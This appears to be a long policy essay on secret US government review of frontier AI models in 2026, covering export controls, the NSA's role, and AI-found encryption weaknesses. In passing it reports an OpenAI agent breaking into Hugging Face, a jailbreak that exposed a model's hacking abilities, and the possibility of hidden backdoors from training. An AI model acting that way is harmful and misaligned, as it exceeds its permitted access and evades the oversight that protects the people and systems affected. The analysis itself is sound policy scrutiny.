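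Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for developing or releasing a model. On paper, a company can skip the review or release its model despite a bad result. But the agencies keep their powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The Brennan Center also pointed to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning to companies that might refuse. A final clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court, so a developer could not sue officials for breaking the order's terms.

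Trump's order also gave the NSA a part in handling the flaws that models find. In Section 2(d), he told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA and others, to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse could get dangerous flaws repaired much faster, but it could also let the NSA, which exploits such flaws, see many of them before they are fixed. The order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process or forbid the NSA from using what it learns there.

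### The June directive

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed the companion memorandum, NSPM-11. According to Defense One, he told intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the AI industry. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence were to join the NSA in helping developers guard against theft. That help could include joint testing and research, according to the Congressional Research Service.

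No one could control a stolen frontier model, so this help should improve safety. But it made the NSA a close partner of companies whose models it also had to judge. Trump's instruction to quickly get new models to national security staff also gave the agency a reason to keep its reviews short.

The memorandum's rule against vendors disabling a system addressed the Pentagon's stated fear about Anthropic. Trump also required that the AI systems agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A safety researcher might use these adjectives to mean that a model should not escape its developer's control, but in a military contract they also mean that the user should have final authority, not the developer.

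## June–October 2026: secret review in practice

In his order of 2 June, Trump gave officials until 1 August to set up the secret test and the voluntary review. The government began controlling who could use new models well before that deadline. By the end of June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models, and OpenAI had limited a launch at the administration's request. Most public accounts of these decisions come from unnamed officials and industry sources, and few documents are public.

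### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI was to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

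The newspaper linked the halt to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. That concern would justify withholding the details of an attack, but it is a weaker reason for withholding scores. Knowing that a model solved 13 of 40 hacking challenges does not help anyone break into a computer, though a criminal might use the score to choose a model. Rivalry inside the government may also have contributed to the halt, since some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in her quoted reply, which described Trump's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort".

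On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued that publication helped American researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He also took the order to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, though the order's wording leaves this open.

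CAISI published again, at least about Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported halt. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then five months old.

Six days later CAISI and Britain's UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The institutes had tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, so the companies were still supplying versions that the public could not use. The text does not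 name those models, though that same month UK AISI published its own analysis naming Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as two models that had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

On 6 December, NIST's list of the centre's work included a later assessment of another Chinese model and new guidance on testing methods. It included no evaluation of a named new American model from 2025, early 2026 or the period since the halt, so CAISI seems to have stopped publishing full reports of that kind well before the instruction to stop. Outsiders can check the list, but nobody has published the instruction.

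No company had anything to refuse in this episode. It may even have hurt developers, because a good public result from a government tester would have helped them win customers. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI only the week before.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

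Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the order to a jailbreak, apparently reported by Amazon, that officials feared would give unapproved users Fable's hacking abilities. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks. If so, the order was partly meant to give the government time to strengthen its own defences, a concern that repairing Fable's safeguards would not have met.

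The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Outsiders could read it because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions that the department cited:

- A regulation on military-intelligence uses by people in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter covered foreigners from everywhere, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.
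- A section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither provision settles whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable's users get answers but never see the model's weights or source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

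The department's best reply may be that a developer can use distillation, training its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But people can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as an export. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain". The department had a stronger case regarding some of Anthropic's foreign employees, since anyone who works directly with the weights probably receives the technology.

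The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, when Anthropic's customers had been without the models for 11 days. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted 19 days, ending about 1 July. She noted that universities, health systems and banks had discovered that a government decision could cut off an important supplier without published criteria or a defined way to restore access.

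The NSA, which was to judge models' hacking abilities, also lost at least some of its access to a leading model because of another department's order. DiMolfetta's two unnamed sources said that some analysts had received notice on a Friday in June, but that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. An unnamed official told *The Economist*'s defence editor that the NSA's red teams could no longer use Mythos because their authority to do so came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations.

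The same official was correcting Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner had said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, told him that within hours Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems." The official said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-team test of internal networks. Warner could still be right about the result, because a red team also tries to break in. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell how much of his account was wrong.

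They could see even less of the evidence against Fable. The letter and the shutdown were visible, but as Transformer pointed out, the government had not based its decision on any formal test or agreed threshold. Transformer accepted that the state should be able to stop a truly dangerous model, and noted that Anthropic thought so too. It objected that the administration had acted after the release, under a law meant for something else, against a company it was already fighting in court. That made it hard to tell whether the decision was a safety measure or a punishment. Either way, Anthropic had turned down an informal request and then lost its two leading models for almost three weeks.

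### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI agreed to a similar request two weeks after the order against Anthropic. On 26 June it offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited release as "bad news". The company said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

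| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | asked for a pause, according to an unnamed official, then used export controls | asked for a limited launch |
| When it acted | days after Fable's public release | before the public release |
| Who could use the models | none of Anthropic's customers | a small group of partners |
| How long it lasted | 19 days | about two weeks |
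| What outsiders could check | the Commerce Department's letter and the shutdown | statements by OpenAI and Altman |
| What refusal cost or risked | loss of both models | unknown, but Anthropic's had just gone offline |

Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing the partners. RANE, a risk analysis firm, wrote that the government had vetted them, and the payments news site PYMNTS wrote that the administration had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from a courtesy to a request for permission.

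It is also unclear how the restriction ended. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, treated this as proof that companies now needed official approval. But the phrase was Axios' own, and OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, so it did not legally need approval. De Mooy argued more convincingly that the episode left undefined when the 30-day review period starts, what would justify extending it and what happens when it runs out.

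OpenAI did not say what it expected to happen if it refused, but it had just seen the government use export controls against a competitor that had reportedly turned down a similar request. Its cooperation is therefore weak evidence that the process was voluntary in practice.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but would not disclose its contents. The order made the hacking test secret but did not classify the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

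Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. On 4 August, administration staff reviewed the text with companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among those at the review, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds the chipmaker Nvidia. Axios later reported that the White House did not let people scan or photograph the document, so even the invited companies were relying partly on memory.

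Everything publicly known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. According to Axios' sources, it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. One source paraphrased the definition as "you know what I mean". During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials from several offices would take part. They reportedly encouraged companies to hand over models close to release rather than early versions.

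This description does not fully match the order. Trump had told the NSA's director to decide which models were covered, using a threshold of hacking ability, but "national security risks" could include much more, such as help with biological weapons. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether involving several offices dilutes the NSA's influence over a review or whether the agency still makes the important decision before the others see the model.

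The security measures are sensible protection against theft, and access logs would help investigators find a leak. The logs could also show whether an agency had used a model for something other than testing, but only if someone independent could read them. None of Axios' sources described an independent check of the logs or a rule against spying with a model under review.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, and its text reportedly rules out reading it as a restriction on them after release. One practical defence is that a voluntary American review cannot bind a Chinese developer. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). But the review could have covered American open-weight models before release, when it matters most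 because no company can recall weights that others have downloaded.

The choice also means that the public can read CAISI's assessments of open-weight Chinese models, which fall outside the framework, but not the government's secret reviews of the stronger American models.

The White House has not identified the trusted partners that may use covered models before general release. By early August roughly 100 organisations had access, De Mooy wrote, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and Britain did not reply. The Center for American Progress warned of a hypothetical abuse in which an administration secretly gave one political party early access and refused the other. Voters would have no way of finding out without a list of partners.

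Smaller developers had a more immediate complaint. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported critics' concern that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Companies that know the rules can plan launches around a 30-day review, but others may have to guess whether their models are covered. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that smaller and open-source companies had generally been absent from the White House's meetings. This matters less if the framework covers only a few leading models, as Axios' sources expected, but a small company can't be sure it falls below the threshold without knowing what the threshold is.

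In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) is polite about the administration's aims but says the framework "must be public". Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the other main organiser was the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

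Axios reported that week that the framework's final text also had no process for companies to publicly report incidents like the one that summer, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A White House official replied that work with industry to implement the framework was continuing. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

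### Whether this was licensing

Critics from different political camps said that the administration had in effect created a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the right-leaning technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation posted on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, described the approvals to Politico as "an opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. The Center for American Progress argued that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. It also accepted that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos.

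The administration answers that the scheme is voluntary and narrow. The order disclaims any mandatory licence, the review lasts at most 30 days, and the reported framework excludes open models and probably most companies with less advanced ones. The legal website Just Security gives this some support, arguing that the order could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

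That is true of the order, but the Commerce Department used a different law against Anthropic. An unnamed source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A company that declined a review might therefore lose goodwill, contracts or, as Anthropic did, its product.

The critics' main evidence dates from June, before the framework existed. It is good evidence that officials would use other powers when a company refused an informal request, but it does not establish that they would punish a company for skipping the August review. The later report that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models would, if accurate, strengthen their case.

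### The NSA's plans and the new task force

In August 2026, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, spoke of wanting access to "all the models" at an intelligence conference in Bethesda, Maryland, and said the agency intended to use it. He added that the agency was having many conversations with frontier model companies. Unlike most of the evidence from that summer, these statements came from a senior official speaking on the record.

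Defense One noted that Kosiba did not name the companies or models the agency used, or disclose whether any developer had given it an unreleased model. His remarks did not establish that the review programme was running. "All the models" went well beyond the reported framework, which covered only the most capable closed models, so the agency evidently wanted to use models as well as decide which ones were dangerous. Kosiba said that staff would always "double-, triple-check" that such use complied with the law, but these were the NSA's own checks, which outsiders could not inspect.

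A company that refused the NSA would lose a customer and possibly some goodwill with the agency, whose director decides which models are covered. Kosiba made no threat, and the agency may keep its purchasing separate from those decisions. But a developer negotiating with the NSA cannot be sure of that, and may be reluctant to refuse.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also be members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). In May, Commerce officials had fought a proposal to put a model-testing centre under Clayton's office. Clayton's leadership of the new force gave the intelligence agencies a stronger position in AI policy, although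 it is a task force and not a testing centre.

The task force's name reflected Trump's order that the government call AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, described NASA hurrying to change its communications and computer systems to match. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same duties as in 2025, including leading "unclassified evaluations".

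## October–December 2026: AI findings about encryption and the NSA's request to pause

The government's summer reviews covered finished or nearly finished models. By autumn the NSA was also asking companies to stop a whole line of research, because their models were helping to find weaknesses in encryption. The public learned of this in the first week of December, mostly from short official statements and news reports citing unnamed sources.

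### From open papers to private reports

Anthropic had published its earlier results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected systems in use.

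Outsiders could check results like these. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, explained that when an attack runs in a few hours, as the one on a weaker version of HAWK did, the company can share the code so anyone can test whether it recovers keys. A small speed-up like the one against AES is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

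The companies took later findings to the government first, and the public heard nothing for months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes its attacks on HAWK and shortened AES | the company's own account |
| From the summer | Companies privately tell the NSA and CAISI about faster progress | one press report |
| October | Anthropic pauses its AI cryptography research | one unnamed source |
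| November | Google's cryptography research almost stops | unnamed sources |
| By 30 November | OpenAI pauses possible breakthroughs | press reports |
| 2 December | The NSA and other agencies issue warnings | public statements |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | joint statement |
| 6 December | Axios and Reuters report on the NSA's role | unnamed or unstated sources |

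The fullest account of the pauses is a Reuters report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), whose two sources said all three companies had stopped at the NSA's request. VandeHei, writing for Axios the same day, thought it was unclear whether all three had stopped. He reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption itself.

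Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement, which does not mention a pause. Anthropic also published new papers on cryptography on 30 November, although its research had reportedly been on hold since October. The papers may describe work finished before the pause, or the pause may not have covered all research.

### The warnings of 2 December

In its press release, the NSA (2026) told owners of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These encryption and signature methods should withstand attacks by quantum computers, which could solve some mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers. The agency wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called these discoveries,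 together with existing concerns about quantum computers, "a significant threat".

On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office issued a more reassuring joint statement, saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

These two descriptions are compatible. Cryptographers call a cipher broken when someone finds an attack clearly faster than the best one previously known, even if it is still far too slow to use. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve, a size that many websites use, takes about 2^128 steps. The table compares it with two hypothetical attacks, assuming a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

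| Steps needed | Time to find one key |
|---|---|
| 2^128, the best published method | 11 trillion years |
| 2^100, an invented example | 40,000 years |
| 2^80, an invented example | 14 days |

The first hypothetical attack would make the curve about 270 million times weaker without yet endangering anyone's messages. The second would let a rich state read selected messages but would still cost too much for ordinary criminals. Officials could reasonably describe either as significant but not "immediate and widespread". Without the actual number of steps, outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth, or how much further the attack would have to improve to become dangerous.

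VandeHei's report that the companies thought they plausibly could break encryption, given enough computing power, leaves room for the same range.

The NSA had already planned much of this transition, and its warning came shortly before a 1 January deadline tied to its list of approved post-quantum algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). But Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, said a warning like this was "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Eight companies backed the call for faster change: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

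Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the discovery behind the warning, telling the *Financial Times*, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). He said it concerned algorithms in current use but posed no immediate threat.

Whitehouse's statement is better evidence than the American statements alone, because he vouched for the result rather than just repeating that companies had reported one. But the NSA had briefed his centre, which belongs to GCHQ, an agency that also breaks codes. No civilian body or university researcher has publicly confirmed the finding.

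### What the companies disclosed and withheld

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", so no programmer had introduced them by mistake and no ordinary software patch would remove them. The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

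They did not name any algorithm, disclose their methods or exact discovery dates, or say whether both companies had found the same weaknesses. They also restricted access to the findings.

There are good reasons to keep an attack secret while people still depend on the cipher. Even the cipher's name would help an attacker, who could aim a capable model at it, but the name would also help defenders decide which of thousands of systems to replace first. A company that can recover keys could prove it without revealing its method by recovering a key that someone else generated, but this would reveal which cipher was weak. If the attack is only a theoretical improvement, the company can't demonstrate it this way, and outsiders would need to see the mathematics to check the claim.

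Some people had been told more than others. In a post collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Cloudflare could therefore plan its repairs with information that its customers and smaller competitors did not have.

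In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) collected the main theories from people who had not been told the secret. According to Soghoian, the cryptographic programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word in their own sense. Rob Joyce, by then out of government, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

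Investors reacted before they had the details. Bitcoin, which uses an elliptic curve to verify who owns coins, lost more than 20% of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). Soghoian worried more about hurried upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can bring down important systems.

NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published only one short statement, on 3 December, which Soghoian found was not linked from its home page or news pages. NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring its older standards. But its assurance seemed to refer to Anthropic's published papers and not to the secret findings. VandeHei reported that the companies had told CAISI, part of NIST, about the findings, but it is not publicly known whether NIST's cryptographers saw the details.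 Soghoian, a critic of the NSA, acknowledged that it had given the public more useful technical information than anyone else.

Anthropic and OpenAI's own plans are perhaps the best public clue to how serious the findings are, because both companies know what they found and have chosen to pay for an early change to post-quantum encryption. American and British authorities had aimed to finish that change by the start of 2031, as ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports. The companies now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, at least three and a half years ahead of that target, and earlier for critical systems.

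### Why the new standards are said to be safe

The companies' explanation is that the post-quantum standards use different mathematics. RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a number into its prime factors. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes searching, and nobody has published a practical method for numbers hundreds of digits long. Elliptic-curve methods depend on the difficulty of finding s from the points P and sP, as in Dual EC. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems.

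Most of NIST's post-quantum standards rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attacker's problem can be written as a set of equations with small deliberate errors. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The owner calculates 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which leaves 7, then adds an error of 1 and publishes the equation as 2x + 7y = 8. Without the errors, two such equations would normally be enough to find x and y by school algebra. With errors and hundreds of unknowns, the same algebra multiplies the errors until the answer is useless.

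A faster way to factor numbers, or to find s on a curve, gives no obvious help with these equations, so there is good reason to expect the new standards to survive this discovery. But outsiders cannot check how far a secret method extends, and this reasoning does not rule out an attack on lattices themselves.

AI models are already being used to look for weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's papers of 30 November were about lattice cryptography, and the joint statement describes them as unrelated to the secret weaknesses. Soghoian reported that outside cryptographers had examined the papers and judged them interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. HAWK was also designed to resist quantum computers, and Mythos Preview helped to weaken it before anyone had adopted it as a standard. To allow for such discoveries, the NSA recommends "cryptographic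 agility", which means building systems so that their owners can replace one algorithm with another.

### The code-breaker's interest

A weakness in a cipher is most useful to a code-breaking agency while its targets still use the cipher and few others know about the flaw. The companies reported their findings to the NSA months before the public had any warning. A pause in research makes others less likely to learn the same thing. If the NSA could also see future findings first, it would get a similar head start each time.

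On 2 December, however, the agency acted against this interest by issuing a public warning. Foreign governments also read its advice, and those that follow it will stop using ciphers that the NSA might have been able to break. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than the companies had expected and that they welcomed it. With Dual EC, the NSA had resisted repairs that would have closed the suspected backdoor. This time it told users to replace vulnerable systems quickly, which is evidence that defence influenced the decision.

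It is unclear whether the NSA also used the findings to gather intelligence, and no public evidence shows that it did. Two companies had found weaknesses separately within months, so the agency could hardly expect to be the only one to know for long, and the government's own networks were exposed. But replacing a cipher does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted data to read later. American intelligence could in principle do the same with recorded foreign traffic, even after its targets had upgraded.

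Outsiders cannot measure the agency's head start because the companies are withholding, among other details, when each made its discovery and when it told the government. The NSA's release does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government's procedure for deciding whether to reveal a flaw.

Soghoian also raised the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Whitehouse's word "new" counts against this if he meant new to British and American code-breakers, but he may have meant only new to published science. Only people with access to the agency's secrets could say whether it knew. Wheatley reported that Soghoian told Reuters outsiders never know whether it is "the sword or the shield calling the shots".

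### The rules under consideration

Reuters' two sources said the NSA was considering lasting restrictions and had shown them to AI companies. The proposals would:

- require US security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work;
- limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with AI;
- give the NSA the first look at any significant AI-assisted code-breaking result.

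The companies had already taken steps towards the last two. They had reported their findings to the government before telling the public, and in their joint statement they promised stronger safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The clearances would be a bigger change. Governments often require them for contractors on secret projects but, as Reuters noted, have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

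The requirement would be hardest on the many foreign researchers at American AI companies, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. One source said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own results classified and then be forbidden to read them. Under the 1981 voluntary review, by contrast, authors could ignore the NSA's advice and publish.

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant the proposals as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. It is therefore too early to judge whether the proposals would be lawful. They might become informal requests, like those that reportedly led to the pauses.

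In a podcast aired on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said encryption was something of a special case because the government had such a strong interest in it. He thought the government was right to decide how companies do such work and "who sees what when".

Altman has a point, since a private company that finds a weakness in everyone's encryption should not decide alone who hears of it. His company also has reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. But his argument is for letting the government decide, and it would apply equally to a civilian agency that does not break codes.

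### The case for continuing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argued publicly for more research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) carries the summary "stress-testing cryptography strengthens it". People trust a cipher because many capable researchers have tried to break it and failed. If the most capable researchers or models have to stop trying, a cipher's survival becomes weaker evidence that it is secure.

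Goldwasser also argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument approvingly in their joint statement, although both had reportedly paused their own research. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) adds that she did not think the findings showed that current encryption was failing. She co-founded Duality Technologies and so has a business interest in the field, but readers can judge her argument about adversaries without relying on her word.

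The two companies' separate discoveries support her. If two laboratories can find weaknesses of this kind within a few months, a third probably can too, and it need not be American. Soghoian put it more bluntly: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The comparison is rough because the 90 days refer to the models' general abilities, and a Chinese company would still have to apply its models to this problem.

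The day after the Reuters report, Castro (2026) made a similar case in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. He argued that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

Officials who favour a pause can answer that a finished attack is easier to steal than to invent. If a rival would need another year to find a method, writing it down at a company that spies may have penetrated could bring the danger forward by a year. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause while companies improve their security and users begin to change ciphers. It weakens over time, because other laboratories keep working and the people replacing the old ciphers need to know whether the new ones are sound. Green made a related point in July, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that "this could not be a better time for AI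 to get good at cryptanalysis". The world was already changing its ciphers, and a weakness is easier to fix if it is found before billions of devices depend on the replacement.

### The reported rejections

VandeHei's claim that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" has little to do with encryption. He also said that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that it was unclear why officials kept this secret. Overall, though, he approved of how the government handled the encryption findings.

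The claim comes from one outlet. VandeHei named no model, company or date and did not describe his source, even as an unnamed official. "Pulled back" might refer to cases already known, such as the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 or the limited launch of GPT-5.6. But "rejected" suggests a refusal that a company obeyed, which would be hard to reconcile with an executive order that calls the review voluntary.

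When reposting the article on the forum LessWrong, interstice (2026) wrote in the introduction that the NSA had rejected the models. But VandeHei had attributed the rejections to the administration, which could mean the Commerce Department or the White House.

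## What secret testing does to independent evaluation and safety claims

If the administration did reject several models in 2026, officials knew something about them that customers and outside researchers did not. Secret tests may help a government make better decisions, but everyone else has to judge a model knowing, at most, that somebody tested it.

### How far the history of cryptography applies

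The NSA wanted DES to be strong enough for American banks but not so strong that it would hamper code-breaking. It has a similar conflict of interest over frontier models, because it wants both to keep their hacking abilities from enemies and to use them itself.

Other agencies also depend on the NSA's expertise. The NSA's partners under Executive Order 14409 are as poorly placed to dispute its assessment of a model's hacking ability as NIST was to check Dual EC.

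Commercial pressure is another similarity. RSA Security reportedly received $10 million to make Dual EC its default, while each of the Pentagon's AI contracts in 2025 was worth up to $200 million. RUSI points out that giving the government early access can help a company win later contracts. A developer therefore has a reason to cooperate with a secret review even if it doubts that the review is any good.

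The comparison works less well for outside scrutiny. Anyone could study the S-boxes and Dual EC once the government had published them, and even Skipjack became public after five years. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can only send the model requests and study its answers. They can learn a lot this way, including how to get past its refusals, but they see only the version on sale, with its safeguards on, and only the behaviour they think to provoke.

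Test results are also harder to confirm for AI models than for ciphers. An attack on a cipher either recovers the key or fails, and other people can rerun it. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester who holds 10,000 conversations still has a 37% chance of never seeing it, so two honest testers could easily disagree about whether the model misbehaves.

Outside cryptographers took about 15 years to work out what the NSA had done to the S-boxes in DES, but people were still using DES by then. OpenAI, by contrast, offered GPT-5.6 to its first partners in June 2026 and had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. A similar 15-year wait would last until 2041, when hardly anyone will care whether officials judged GPT-5.6 correctly. This limits the damage from any single wrong verdict, but it also makes late scrutiny of little use to a model's customers. The agency's testing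 methods may outlast many models, and outsiders can't see those methods at all.

The NSA has less opportunity to tamper with frontier models than it had with DES, which it helped to design, or Dual EC, which it supplied, because companies build the models themselves. Someone who controls a model's training could in theory hide a backdoor that outside testing would miss, but no public evidence shows that any agency has planted one. The known risk is that the NSA can influence what people learn about a model and who gets to use it.

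### What silence is worth

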